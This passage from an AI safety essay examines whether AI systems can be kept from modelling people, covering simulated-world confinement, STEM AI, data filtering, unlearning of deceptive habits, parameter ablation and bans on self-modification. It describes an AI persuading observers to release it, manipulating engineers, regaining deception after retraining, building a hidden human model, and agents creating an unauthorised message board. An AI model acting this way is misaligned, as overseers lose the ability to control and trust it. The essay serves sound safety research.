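One commenter said this sounded like magical thinking, and offered a counterexample. A data scientist at a police department wants to help detectives spend their time on crimes they can solve. She trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on the department's crime database to predict whether a case will be solved. The formula contains some information about how detectives and criminals behave, but nobody would reject the project on the grounds that the formula was too close to a program for planning the perfect crime.

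The commenter is right about the formula, which only returns a probability, so a small error in it makes that probability less accurate. But an AI that already chooses among designs and descriptions would need no new skill to manipulate the engineer if someone added predicted approval to its score. How easily a system that models people could come to manipulate them therefore depends on what else it does with its predictions.

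*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this difference. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have knowledge but no goals, and would have no freedom in choosing its output because it would only give the best available estimate of a probability. The design removes agency but keeps models of people. It needs them because its designers want it to distinguish whether a statement is true from why a person, who may be lying or mistaken, made it.

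Garrabrant later gave a different account of closeness in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021). He said he mainly worried that an overseer looking inside a system could not tell whether it was modeling people or manipulating them. The estimates that help an AI explain a valve failure to an engineer would also help it hide the failure, whereas thinking about physics should look quite different from both modeling and manipulating people. He was less worried that a system that models people would spontaneously start manipulating them.

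This argument is better because nobody has to separate good thinking about people from bad. An overseer can prohibit all thinking about people, provided the system can still do something important without it. Garrabrant thought twenty years of serious effort might make it possible to tell whether a very intelligent system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thought about people was trying to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it becomes harder when the task itself is close to manipulation.

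### Three ways to keep the knowledge out

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (October 2009) records the rules he gave in a talk: create the AI in a simulation, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. A red pill, a term from the film *The Matrix*, is anything inside the simulation that would let its inhabitants out. People would watch the AI, but it should not be able to see their reactions, because it could use them to learn how to persuade people to release it.

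In a 2010 paper, Chalmers conceded that an AI in a perfectly sealed simulated world would be useless to people because it could not affect them. Even watching it lets some information out. He therefore thought it equally necessary to keep information from getting in. An AI that could read human texts would learn a lot about human psychology, and could then behave in ways that led observers to let it out. Even without texts, it might learn something about its designers from the quirks of the world they had made. He concluded that a simulation would almost certainly fail to confine a superintelligence that wanted to escape, but could give people some time to study weaker systems first.

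Hiding the observers' reactions is also difficult in practice. If they restart the simulation or give the AI more computing power because of something they saw, they reveal something about what they like. And to help with a real reactor, the AI has to learn about a world that resembles ours. Chalmers noted that simulating realistic physics would take an enormous amount of computation. A simpler world would take less, but an AI that had mastered it would know less about how steel and water behave.

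*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a way to use real science without the simulated world. The proposed "STEM AI" would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a neural network is computing, to check that it was not modeling anything else. Hubinger expected such a system to be far less able to trick people. He also thought progress on purely scientific problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI would produce.

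A model that reasons only about science could build another model that reasons about people. To prevent this, Hubinger suggested either keeping the trained model from running any goal-directed search of its own or limiting any such search to pursuing immediate results. He hoped both would be easier to enforce in a system that did not model people, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself.

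STEM AI also could not help align later AI systems, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people at all. Hubinger said that none of his other ten proposals had this limitation. STEM AI might therefore speed up the technology needed to build dangerous AI without making that AI any safer. Hubinger considered directing it towards projects that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work.

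Yudkowsky suggested never training an AI to predict agents who model other agents, a rule that excludes tasks by their structure rather than their subject. He wanted a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at predicting how others would respond to its actions. He warned that a generally intelligent AI might learn to model other agents anyway. Even if the measure worked, he said, it would not make the AI safe, because by default the AI would openly plot to kill its operators.

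The benefit is that the operators would see the plot, but they would still have to respond well. Yudkowsky expected many developers to train the AI until the visible plotting stopped. If they kept trying new methods, they would eventually find a method that seemed to work wherever they could observe plots but would fail in a more complex setting where they could not.

### What tasks reveal about people

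All three methods depend on giving the AI work that contains little information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks that seem neutral contain some. Designing a transit system requires facts about when people travel and how far they will walk. Abstract puzzles reveal something about their writers, especially if the writers chose them to stand in for problems people care about.

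Another commenter on their essay argued that this affects almost every useful concept. For example, designers who want to measure an AI's side effects have to decide which changes in the world count as different, and they usually base this on what people value. The commenter suggested that quantum field theory might be the only knowledge without an implicit human element, but was not certain even of that. The reply was that designers want to avoid particular dangers and do not need to remove every trace of humanity. This seems right when the traces are small. The standard height of a door reveals something about human bodies, but it would not help an AI deceive an engineer.

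The same commenter made a more worrying suggestion. Any competitive system may have to model people to some extent, and if developers push hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may become implicit and hard to find. Such a system would model people less, but the kind of detector the behaviorist genie needs would be more likely to miss the modelling that remained.

In the conversation with Garrabrant, Shah proposed placing human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10 and said that a system's position depends mainly on its task. An AI that designs better transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if people supervise it, while one that sells things has to learn about customers. He favoured using AI for physics and engineering rather than for sales and marketing. Restricting tasks this way is much easier than building a behaviorist genie and needs no detector.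 It reduces what a system learns about people but sets no firm limit.

### The loss of usefulness

Without a human model, an AI cannot guess what people meant by an instruction, so somebody has to describe the task completely. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit descriptions usually leave out things people care about. The transit AI, told to minimise the average journey time, might remove all the stops in a thinly populated district. The city could add a rule against this, but only after someone noticed the problem. People, or other systems that don't model people, would have to turn every vague wish into an exact specification.

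Shah argued that strictly limiting an AI's ability to model people also limits its general usefulness. He started from the set of all possible behaviours and asked how much information it takes to select the one that people want. Each bit of information halves the set, so twenty bits reduce it to about one-millionth of its size. The most useful AI would obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But an AI with that much information would understand people very well, and so could model them.

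Some technical work would lose little if the system did not model people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does superhuman scientific work in a narrow field without such a model. General scientific reasoning is more difficult. Shah thought an AI could learn it far more easily from people than discover it through something like evolution, and he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without modeling people.

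A developer who accepted the loss might also be overtaken by one who did not. Shah thought the sacrifice would be feasible only if the world coordinated very strongly, or if one developer had a large lead and used it to change the world's situation before anyone caught up. In the second case, the developer's AI could not predict how society would respond to anything it did, so people would have to do most of the planning.

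### When oversight itself teaches

Developers can judge an AI by its results or by how it reached them. For the reactor AI, they might judge results by running a simulation and recording the temperature. To judge the process, they might have engineers read the AI's reasoning and mark the steps they consider sound. Many alignment researchers want process feedback because it can catch a dangerous line of thought before it leads to action. However, each mark also gives the AI information about the engineers.

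Garrabrant argued that this could defeat the purpose of choosing a task without people in it. Several leading safety proposals have the same problem, including debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Even if the debate is about physics, the systems have to learn what persuades the judge. Shah said he had not appreciated this point before the conversation. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but would add only about 1% in a system that did sales or marketing. He admitted that he had made up the factor of ten.

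If developers give up process feedback, the AI has to find its own way of reasoning. Garrabrant acknowledged that it might then think in an alien way that people would struggle to understand. So designers have to choose between a system that knows little about people but reasons strangely, and one that reasons more like its overseers but has learned about them. Garrabrant did not claim to know which was more dangerous. Because the risks were so different, he wanted researchers to investigate both, and he thought they had neglected systems without human models.

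Shah would not have put resources into this approach. He thought a science-only AI might be the safer choice while it was only somewhat more intelligent than people. But a vastly more intelligent one would probably want resources and could quickly learn about the people who controlled them, much as an AI with a general ability to learn could rebuild a missing skill. Neither Shah nor Garrabrant thought the approach was likely to succeed, but only Shah believed there was a better alternative.

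### Whether needing the restriction is a warning sign

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed several of the proposals that rely on human feedback, criticised the behaviorist genie in a comment on Arbital. He said it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, and he doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but would be in trouble once it started thinking about people. He thought this would indicate a deep fault in the AI that would probably cause harm in some other way.

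In a reply that also applies here, a defender of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and experience, so it makes sense to give them an easier task. An alignment method might work for a system with one set of abilities and fail for a system with more. On this view, a system that is safe only without human models may be at the limit of what its developers know how to align.

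Christiano's objection is strongest when the restriction is the only thing that keeps a system safe. A restriction added as a backup is not evidence of a faulty design, since engineers put containment buildings even around reactors they trust. STEM AI is closer to the case where safety depends on the restriction alone, because Hubinger expected the most capable versions to have goals that conflict with people's, unless developers could prevent such goals from arising during training.

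## Taking knowledge of people out of a language model

Developers would have to design a behaviorist genie or a STEM AI from the start around tasks that involve few people. Today's most capable systems are language models, and their training text is full of information about people. A developer who wanted a language model to know less about its overseers could filter the text before training, make the trained model unlearn the subject, or find and disable the parameters that support that knowledge. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from medicine, biology and programming, which are easier to delimit and test than knowledge of people.

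### Filtering documents and filtering words

Developers usually filter training data with a program that discards whole documents on the unwanted subject. This works badly when a document mixes subjects. An article about a hospital's budget might contain one paragraph on a new drug. If the developer keeps the article, the model learns about the drug, and if the developer discards it, the model misses what the article teaches about accounting. Token-level filtering avoids this choice. It works on tokens, the words or parts of words in which language models process text, so it can remove the words about the drug and keep the rest.

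Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that knew no medicine but still knew biology, the subject closest to it. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

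Rathi and Radford used the internal activity of another language model to decide which tokens were medical. Researchers can break this activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Rathi and Radford found 600 that respond to medical themes, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens, so that it covered a whole phrase about fitting a catheter and not just the word "catheter". They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels and used it to label all the training data. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

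They tried two versions of token filtering. In the milder one, the model could read medical words but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter one, which they call removal, they replaced the words with a placeholder.

On two medical exams, the largest filtered models did about as well as someone guessing. On health questions that people commonly search for, another AI judged the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other sciences and the humanities, although token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. Document filtering reduced it more when the two methods removed the same amount of medical ability, whether the filters took out 3% of all tokens or 50%.

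### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express their main result in compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, token removal slowed learning of medical text more than 7,000-fold, so an unfiltered model needs less than one 7,000th of the compute to predict that text equally well. Document filtering slowed it about 30-fold.

Suppose the full training run takes 7,000 hours, or about 292 days. After one hour, an unfiltered model would know as much medicine as the token-filtered model does after the full run. It would match the document-filtered model after about 233 hours, or nearly ten days.

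The slowdown can also be expressed as a difference in model size. To get the most from their compute, developers usually enlarge a model and its training text in the same proportion, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the token-filtered model had about as much medical knowledge as an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line below that size.

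Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a search tool. They ask for tests on models of more than 7 billion parameters.

### How well filtering resists further training

A filtered model can still learn the missing subject later. Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they also retrained a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it through RMU, a leading unlearning method. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as the unlearned model did. The model trained with the milder token filter needed 3 times as much, and the model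 trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

In absolute terms, even a filtered model may need little text to catch up. *DETER* (2026), a later study of medical filtering, found that its largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one on medical text after retraining on 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. When the developers also suppressed the subject during pretraining, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the amount used in pretraining. An engineer who writes 500 words a day to the reactor AI would produce 75,000 words in five months. The AI could learn from those conversations only if its developers kept training it on them, and nobody knows whether it would learn about people as fast as the *DETER* models learned medicine.

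A larger experiment was more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier to keep harmless biology. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

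This does not necessarily contradict *DETER*. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer specific expert-written questions, whereas *DETER* measured how well models predicted medical text in general. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it knows the facts. For manipulation, the style could matter more, because a model that has learned only how engineers tend to talk and respond can already use that to manipulate them.

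The filtered models also did about as well as the unfiltered ones when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining and supplied passages together. An AI working with an engineer constantly receives such passages, because every message reveals what the engineer knows, worries about and has overlooked. A filter on the training data cannot remove that information.

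Developers could still control how a filtered model handled the missing subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models recognised medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered other questions normally. A model that knew little about people might likewise recognise questions about them and decline to answer, which would help with the detector that the behaviorist genie needs. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model filtered in the same way to remove knowledge of people might fail to tell an approved use of human models, such as forecasting demand for electricity, from a forbidden one.

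### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects texts on the unwanted subject, called the forget set, and texts on other subjects, called the retain set. With further training, the developer makes the model worse on the forget set while trying to preserve its performance on the retain set. RMU, for instance, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when the input is text like that in the forget set. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, and it works on a model that somebody else has trained.

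The lost ability usually comes back easily. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with different methods. Almost all of them made the model worse at the target subject, but retraining typically restored the ability at once. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant parts of the network dormant. Training changes only the active parts, so it can no longer erase the dormant ones.

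Sondej and colleagues' own method, MUDMAN, trains a copy of the model to relearn the subject, which reactivates the dormant parts. It then computes the changes that would make the copy forget again and applies them to the original, skipping any that would make the original worse on the retain set. MUDMAN outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%. But the largest model in the study had only 1 billion parameters, and they leave open whether MUDMAN removes an ability or only makes it harder to recover.

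The researchers name manipulation as one of the dangerous skills that models acquire in pretraining, but they tested the method on Python programming and biology. Manipulation might be harder to remove because of the rule that protects the model's other abilities. If a model uses the same parameters to follow an ordinary conversation and to predict what an engineer believes, the rule would block many of the changes needed to remove its ability to predict beliefs.

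Later methods have slowed recovery without preventing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models regained less of the lost knowledge than with earlier methods, but still regained some. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model originally answered 64.8% of questions about hazardous biology correctly. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 38.9%, but a very short period of retraining raised it to 61.0%. With the paper's new method, accuracy was 58.4% after four times as much retraining. That is only about six points below the original score, though the paper calls the ability substantially suppressed at that point.

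### Unlearning a deceptive habit

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) is the unlearning study closest to the concern that an AI will manipulate its overseers. It used two 32-billion-parameter models that answered factual questions correctly in a neutral setting but often affirmed a user's mistake when told to keep the user happy. The models could already answer correctly, so Tang and Khanna tried to remove the link between that instruction and the false answers.

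Training the models to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it removed nearly all of the deception, but the models also began to ignore other parts of their instructions. Asked to keep harmless secrets, such as a surprise for a friend, they kept 2 out of 30, compared with 27 and 28 before. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect this damage. Tang and Khanna then trained the models to acknowledge the pressure explicitly before answering honestly, and added examples of legitimate instructions to follow. Deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% of test questions in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other, and both models again kept nearly all of the secrets.

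Very brief retraining on examples of deception brought most of it back. An automatic detector then flagged 78.6% of the first model's answers, more than before the unlearning, and 59.3% of the second's. Extra training that simulated such an attack made a related version of the method more resistant, but only up to a point, and that version followed its instructions even less closely.

For an AI under supervision, the developer's own later training matters more than an outside attacker, the usual worry with openly released models. Tang and Khanna found that further training on honest answers did not bring the deception back in the versions they checked. Training on an engineer's approval might bring it back, because it can reward deception, as it did for the chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied.

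In any case, the models lost only a habit and kept whatever they had learned about what pleases people, so this kind of unlearning could not support an inability argument.

Removing social behaviour may also require different methods from removing factual knowledge. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) first tried to remove toxic language with an objective designed for dangerous facts, which reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%. A new objective that worked on several layers of the network at once reduced it by 6 to 24%. Toxicity took a different form in different layers and involved many parts of each, so Atil and colleagues doubt that changing a few neurons would be enough.

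### Disabling the parameters for theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for parameters that support theory of mind. Their test stories included one about a person who finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. To answer correctly, a model has to separate what is in the bag from what the person believes is in it.

They first estimated how strongly each parameter affected performance on such stories and selected the most sensitive ones. They then dropped any that were also highly sensitive for ordinary text. Finally, they replaced each remaining parameter with the average value of the others in its part of the network. They tried this with different numbers of parameters and reported the version that harmed theory of mind the most.

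Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, caused a clear decline. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect. The table shows the average score on the stories and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Theory-of-mind score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
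|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.7%, 49.0% | 6.14, 7.46 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 60.8%, 51.7% | 8.30, 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9%, 43.4% | 6.85, 8.12 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8%, 63.4% | 7.77, 7.67 |

Perplexity rose by about a fifth for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal. Most models also did worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and they became worse at repeating a text they had just been given, especially a long one.

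This seems to happen because the selected parameters help a model track word positions. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between words as an angle. The changes disturbed these angles, and the models began to attend to the wrong words. Jamba does not use this technique, and the same procedure did not harm it. In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, one of the researchers said that language models form beliefs and make social inferences with "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words".

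Judging by the individual scores, the procedure probably did not target beliefs very precisely. When a bag or box had a misleading label, Llama3-8B-Instruct's score for saying what the person believed rose from 87.5% to 96.0%. When the container was open and the person could see inside, its score fell from 41.0% to 17.0%. A model that simply answered according to the label more often would show this pattern. The procedure seems more likely to have made the model worse at following the story than to have removed its concept of false belief.

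So the study does not show that theory of mind occupies a small, separate part of a model that a designer could remove. Damaging one part of a model can disable an ability that depends on it, even if the ability is not located there. A reactor AI altered in this way might misread the maintenance manual as well as misjudge what the engineer believes.

### Putting the knowledge in one place

A developer can try to decide during training where the knowledge will go, instead of searching for the relevant parameters afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method in which the developer labels some of the training data as belonging to the unwanted subject, lets that data change only one chosen region of the network, and deletes that region after training.

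This can work even if the labels are incomplete, which matters because nobody could label all knowledge of people. Once a region begins to specialise in a subject, it tends to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a successor method on biology. For any given level of general ability, the resulting model knew less biology than models trained with either a strict or a lenient document filter.

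*Gradient Routing* warns, however, that if two abilities are entangled, removing one may unavoidably damage the other. Routing might reduce the damage but is not guaranteed to prevent it. The paper also suggests keeping the region and using it as an alarm, since strong activity there would show that the model was using the ability. An overseer could then see when the reactor AI was thinking about people, which is the kind of check Garrabrant had in mind.

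### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

Medicine suits these methods unusually well. It has its own vocabulary, most of it appears in a fairly small share of documents, and facts such as the right dose of a drug can't be worked out from unrelated subjects. Knowledge of people is harder to isolate because evidence about them appears in fiction, argument, law, conversation and even some technical writing.

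Suppose a maintenance log records that a technician went to the cabinet for a wrench, found it missing and phoned the night shift. The entry is evidence that people look for things where they last saw them and ask others who may know more, even though it never mentions belief or knowledge. A token filter that hid the words "know" and "believe" would leave this evidence in place, and hiding all such evidence would require hiding most of the log, including the information about maintenance.

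A model can also learn from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French although its training documents were in English, because a few of them quoted French phrases. They also found that when they deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made an accurate filter much less effective. A more aggressive filter can compensate, but it also removes more useful text.

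Filtering out knowledge of people could remove an enormous share of a model's training data. The closest existing example of filtering such a diffuse subject may be *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose filter for discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. People appear in a far larger share of writing than AI does. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that the largest models are already running short of text, and that filters which help small models may hurt larger ones. That paper is about quality filters, but a filter for people would make the shortage worse.

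O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data gave durable protection against dangerous scientific knowledge, but other researchers had much less success using it to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, and fails for general tendencies. Theory of mind is neither precise knowledge nor a general tendency, but it almost certainly does not come from a small part of the data. If this explanation is right, filtering should be a poor way to remove theory of mind.

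Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword lists can remove specific facts, but removing abstract ideas or viewpoints takes more sophisticated classifiers, which are becoming easier to build. A classifier that can find every passage about what people believe and want would also be useful to a government that wanted to control what models say about politics.

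Other evidence, however, suggests that filtering could help. According to *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), much of the text that models learn from, such as news articles, probably does not require a reader to keep track of people with different beliefs, and neither did most of the randomly generated stories in that study. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) found that the ability to handle false beliefs appears relatively late in pretraining and depends on both model size and the amount of training text. Filtering out the most informative passages might therefore delay the skill considerably. The filter would also have to cover the later stages of training, which improved the skill most in the hardest cases.

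A developer could remove narrower subjects instead. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how researchers test and monitor AI systems, and expect that their results would probably carry over. Handbooks on persuasion and descriptions of a plant's approval procedures also cover subjects with clearer limits than human nature, as medicine does. Without this material, the reactor AI would know less about how its overseers work and how to exploit their weaknesses. It would still have a general ability to reason about people, which it could apply to whatever it learned about them later.

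### The experiment that would settle it

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) propose a direct test, which is to train one model on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and another on text without them, then compare their theory of mind. They did not run the experiment, and no published study appears to have done so since.

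The closest available evidence comes from models trained on very limited text. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tested two small models trained on the kind of language adults use with young children, one on ten times as much text as the other. The model trained on more text did better at several kinds of causal and physical reasoning, but both still struggled to reason about what people believe. This suggests that the skills can develop at different rates. The result is weak evidence about filtering, because speech to children is full of references to people and both models did poorly overall.

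Removing a list of mental-state words from the training text would probably not be enough. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models and found that the word "thinks" made them, like people, more likely to attribute a false belief to someone. The models also responded to what a character in a story could have known, though less strongly than people do. A better experiment would therefore compare filters that remove mental-state words with filters that remove whole passages in which people act on different beliefs. It would also need a control model trained with the same amount of text removed at random, to separate the effect of losing knowledge about people from the effect of training on less text.

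The researchers would then have to measure both theory of mind and engineering and physical reasoning at several model sizes. If the slowdown for reasoning about people grew with size while engineering ability was preserved, as biology mostly was in the medical experiment, filtering could offer real protection. If both declined together, a developer could not remove the ability to reason about people without also losing the model's usefulness as an engineering assistant.

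They would also have to test manipulation directly, for example by measuring how often the model gets people to approve wrong answers. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that a model may not need much theory of mind to influence people. Finally, they would have to retest the filtered model after it had worked with people for some time, because if it regained the skill after a few months of conversation, the filtering would protect its overseers only for those months.

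## Limiting what a system may change in itself

A reactor AI built without knowledge of people may still acquire it later. Suppose its operators let it maintain its own software, and the engineer who reviews its reports keeps sending them back with questions. To reduce the questions, the AI writes a small program that records the wording of each report and how long approval took. Within a few months, the program can predict which wordings the engineer will question. The AI now has a crude human model in a file that nobody thought to inspect, though it never intended to manipulate anyone. It could have reached the same result by retraining itself on the engineer's comments or by building a successor that reads them.

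### The known-algorithm agent

A behaviorist genie could use fixed, known algorithms, a design that Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes more fully. Such an AI does not modify itself extensively, and might get its power from a very large computer cluster instead. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

Such an agent can still learn. One commenter defended the idea by arguing that ordinary training of a neural network doesn't count as self-improvement in the relevant sense, because it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. The weights may change, but the learning procedure stays fixed. Another commenter asked about a system that keeps finding better patterns in its data until it has replaced all the ones its designers gave it, but nobody answered.

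In principle, developers would know all of the agent's skills because they had approved each one. Arbital assumes that everything the agent uses has a known algorithm and belongs to a known class of models. Today's language models meet only half of this condition, because their developers know the training algorithm exactly but discover many of a model's skills only by testing it. Developers can know a system's skills from its algorithm only if the algorithm can produce few kinds of skill, as with a program that fits curves to temperatures.

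Building such an agent also doesn't guarantee that it will stay that way. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI that cannot change its own code might likewise build what it lacks from whatever it can reach, as the reactor AI did with its record of approvals. Arbital warns that if an AI thinks very differently from how it would prefer to, catching most such workarounds might take constant supervision, and some could still be missed.

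One commenter saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems helping design AI. On this view, developers who can control this year's systems can safely use them to design next year's, and an AI that builds new systems against their wishes is already out of control. The reply was that AI will probably help make AI more capable without helping keep it under control. Eurisko, an early program, improved itself to some extent, but its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control himself.

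The objection doesn't account for changes that involve no disobedience. The reactor AI, for example, was only trying to write clearer reports. But an inability argument covers only the system people examined, and after even a well-meant change they are relying on a different one.

### Reflective stability

If a system can change itself, its restrictions have to survive the changes it chooses to make. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can modify itself or build a successor, it only chooses versions that think similarly in that respect. A stable agent is not necessarily safe. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because it judges every possible successor by how many paperclips would result.

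A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option with a good enough expected result, is less stable. Suppose it requires an expected score of 90 out of 100. It would approve another satisficer expected to score 92, but it would also approve a maximiser expected to score 99, so its standard doesn't prevent it from becoming a maximiser itself.

A ban on modelling people is harder to preserve than a goal. An agent uses its goal to judge each change to itself, so it tends to reject changes to that goal. Its ignorance of people isn't protected in this way, and makes it worse at anything that depends on them. If the reactor AI's goal is to get its designs built, it will see a version of itself that understands engineers as an upgrade. The online post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues more generally that strong goals act on everything in a highly capable mind,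 so no constraint lasts unless it has to.

A designer could train the AI to prefer staying ignorant, but its safety would then depend on its motives, which an inability argument is supposed to avoid. The preference also might not last. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the question of how an agent that keeps improving itself can be sure it won't change its original goals for the worse. The alternative is to block the change from outside, whatever the AI prefers.

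### What a ban would have to cover

Locking only the weights would not have stopped the reactor AI from writing its program. A ban has to cover at least six kinds of change.

| What could change | A technical block | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Read-only storage, a check of the file before each start, no access to training software | The system repeats its mistakes until the next release |
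| Its own code | A signed copy that the system has no permission to edit | Developers make every repair themselves |
| Stored memory | Deletion after each task, or fixed fields for items such as temperatures and part numbers | Engineers explain the background again each time |
| Tools | A fixed list, with no ability to install or keep new programs | The system cannot prepare for unusual problems |
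| Instructions to copies | No power to start copies or leave them messages | People have to divide up large jobs |
| Help in training the next model | No access to training code, and none of its output in the training data | Development slows down |

Weights are the easiest to lock, because a short code computed from the file will reveal any change. Locking them is worthwhile because a model can become less safe when it trains itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, and all of them had become less safe. In two models tracked through 200 steps of such training, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which operated a computer and chose its own training tasks, stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its caution about phishing websites.

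Tools are much harder to restrict, because a programming language is a tool and can express any computation, including a human model. Developers can run the AI's programs in a sandbox, a closed environment, and delete them after each task, but the AI could still write and use a human model during the task. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models of the time failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time, so such an agent could also easily install someone else's program that profiles its users.

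Messages between copies need to be blocked separately because one run can use a note to pass a skill to the next. Agents in OpenAI's tests found such a channel on their own when they set up an unauthorised message board.

### Development as a separate process

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that an AI system does not have to change itself in order to improve. If he is right, these blocks on self-modification would hold back improvement less than they seem to. A programmer gains no new abilities by writing software for someone else, and an AI development service can likewise create a new capability without modifying itself. It collects data from many copies of the current system, then builds, tests and releases an upgraded version. Drexler thinks this will often work better than self-modification, because a central service can learn from all the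 copies at once.

He also argues that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, tests and chips, and that none of them requires an AI that can do everything. AI development could still produce an agent that transforms itself, and that agent could be dangerous, but developers don't need one to make progress.

The argument relies on separating learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts because of what they can already do. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. Drexler says this separation is standard practice in AI, and that each released version can be "a fixed, stable software object". Developers could examine one version thoroughly, and their findings would hold until the next release.

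Drexler's list of possible development services includes models that predict what people will approve of, which is a problem for a designer who wants to withhold human models. The reactor AI might have no such model, but the service that builds its next version would, and could pass on information about people through the designs and training data it produces. People would have to check the development service as carefully as the reactor AI itself.

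### Learning without changing the weights

A released language model with fixed weights can still learn from examples and notes in its current input, a process researchers call in-context learning. This learning normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, but an agent with stored memory can reload the text for every new task.

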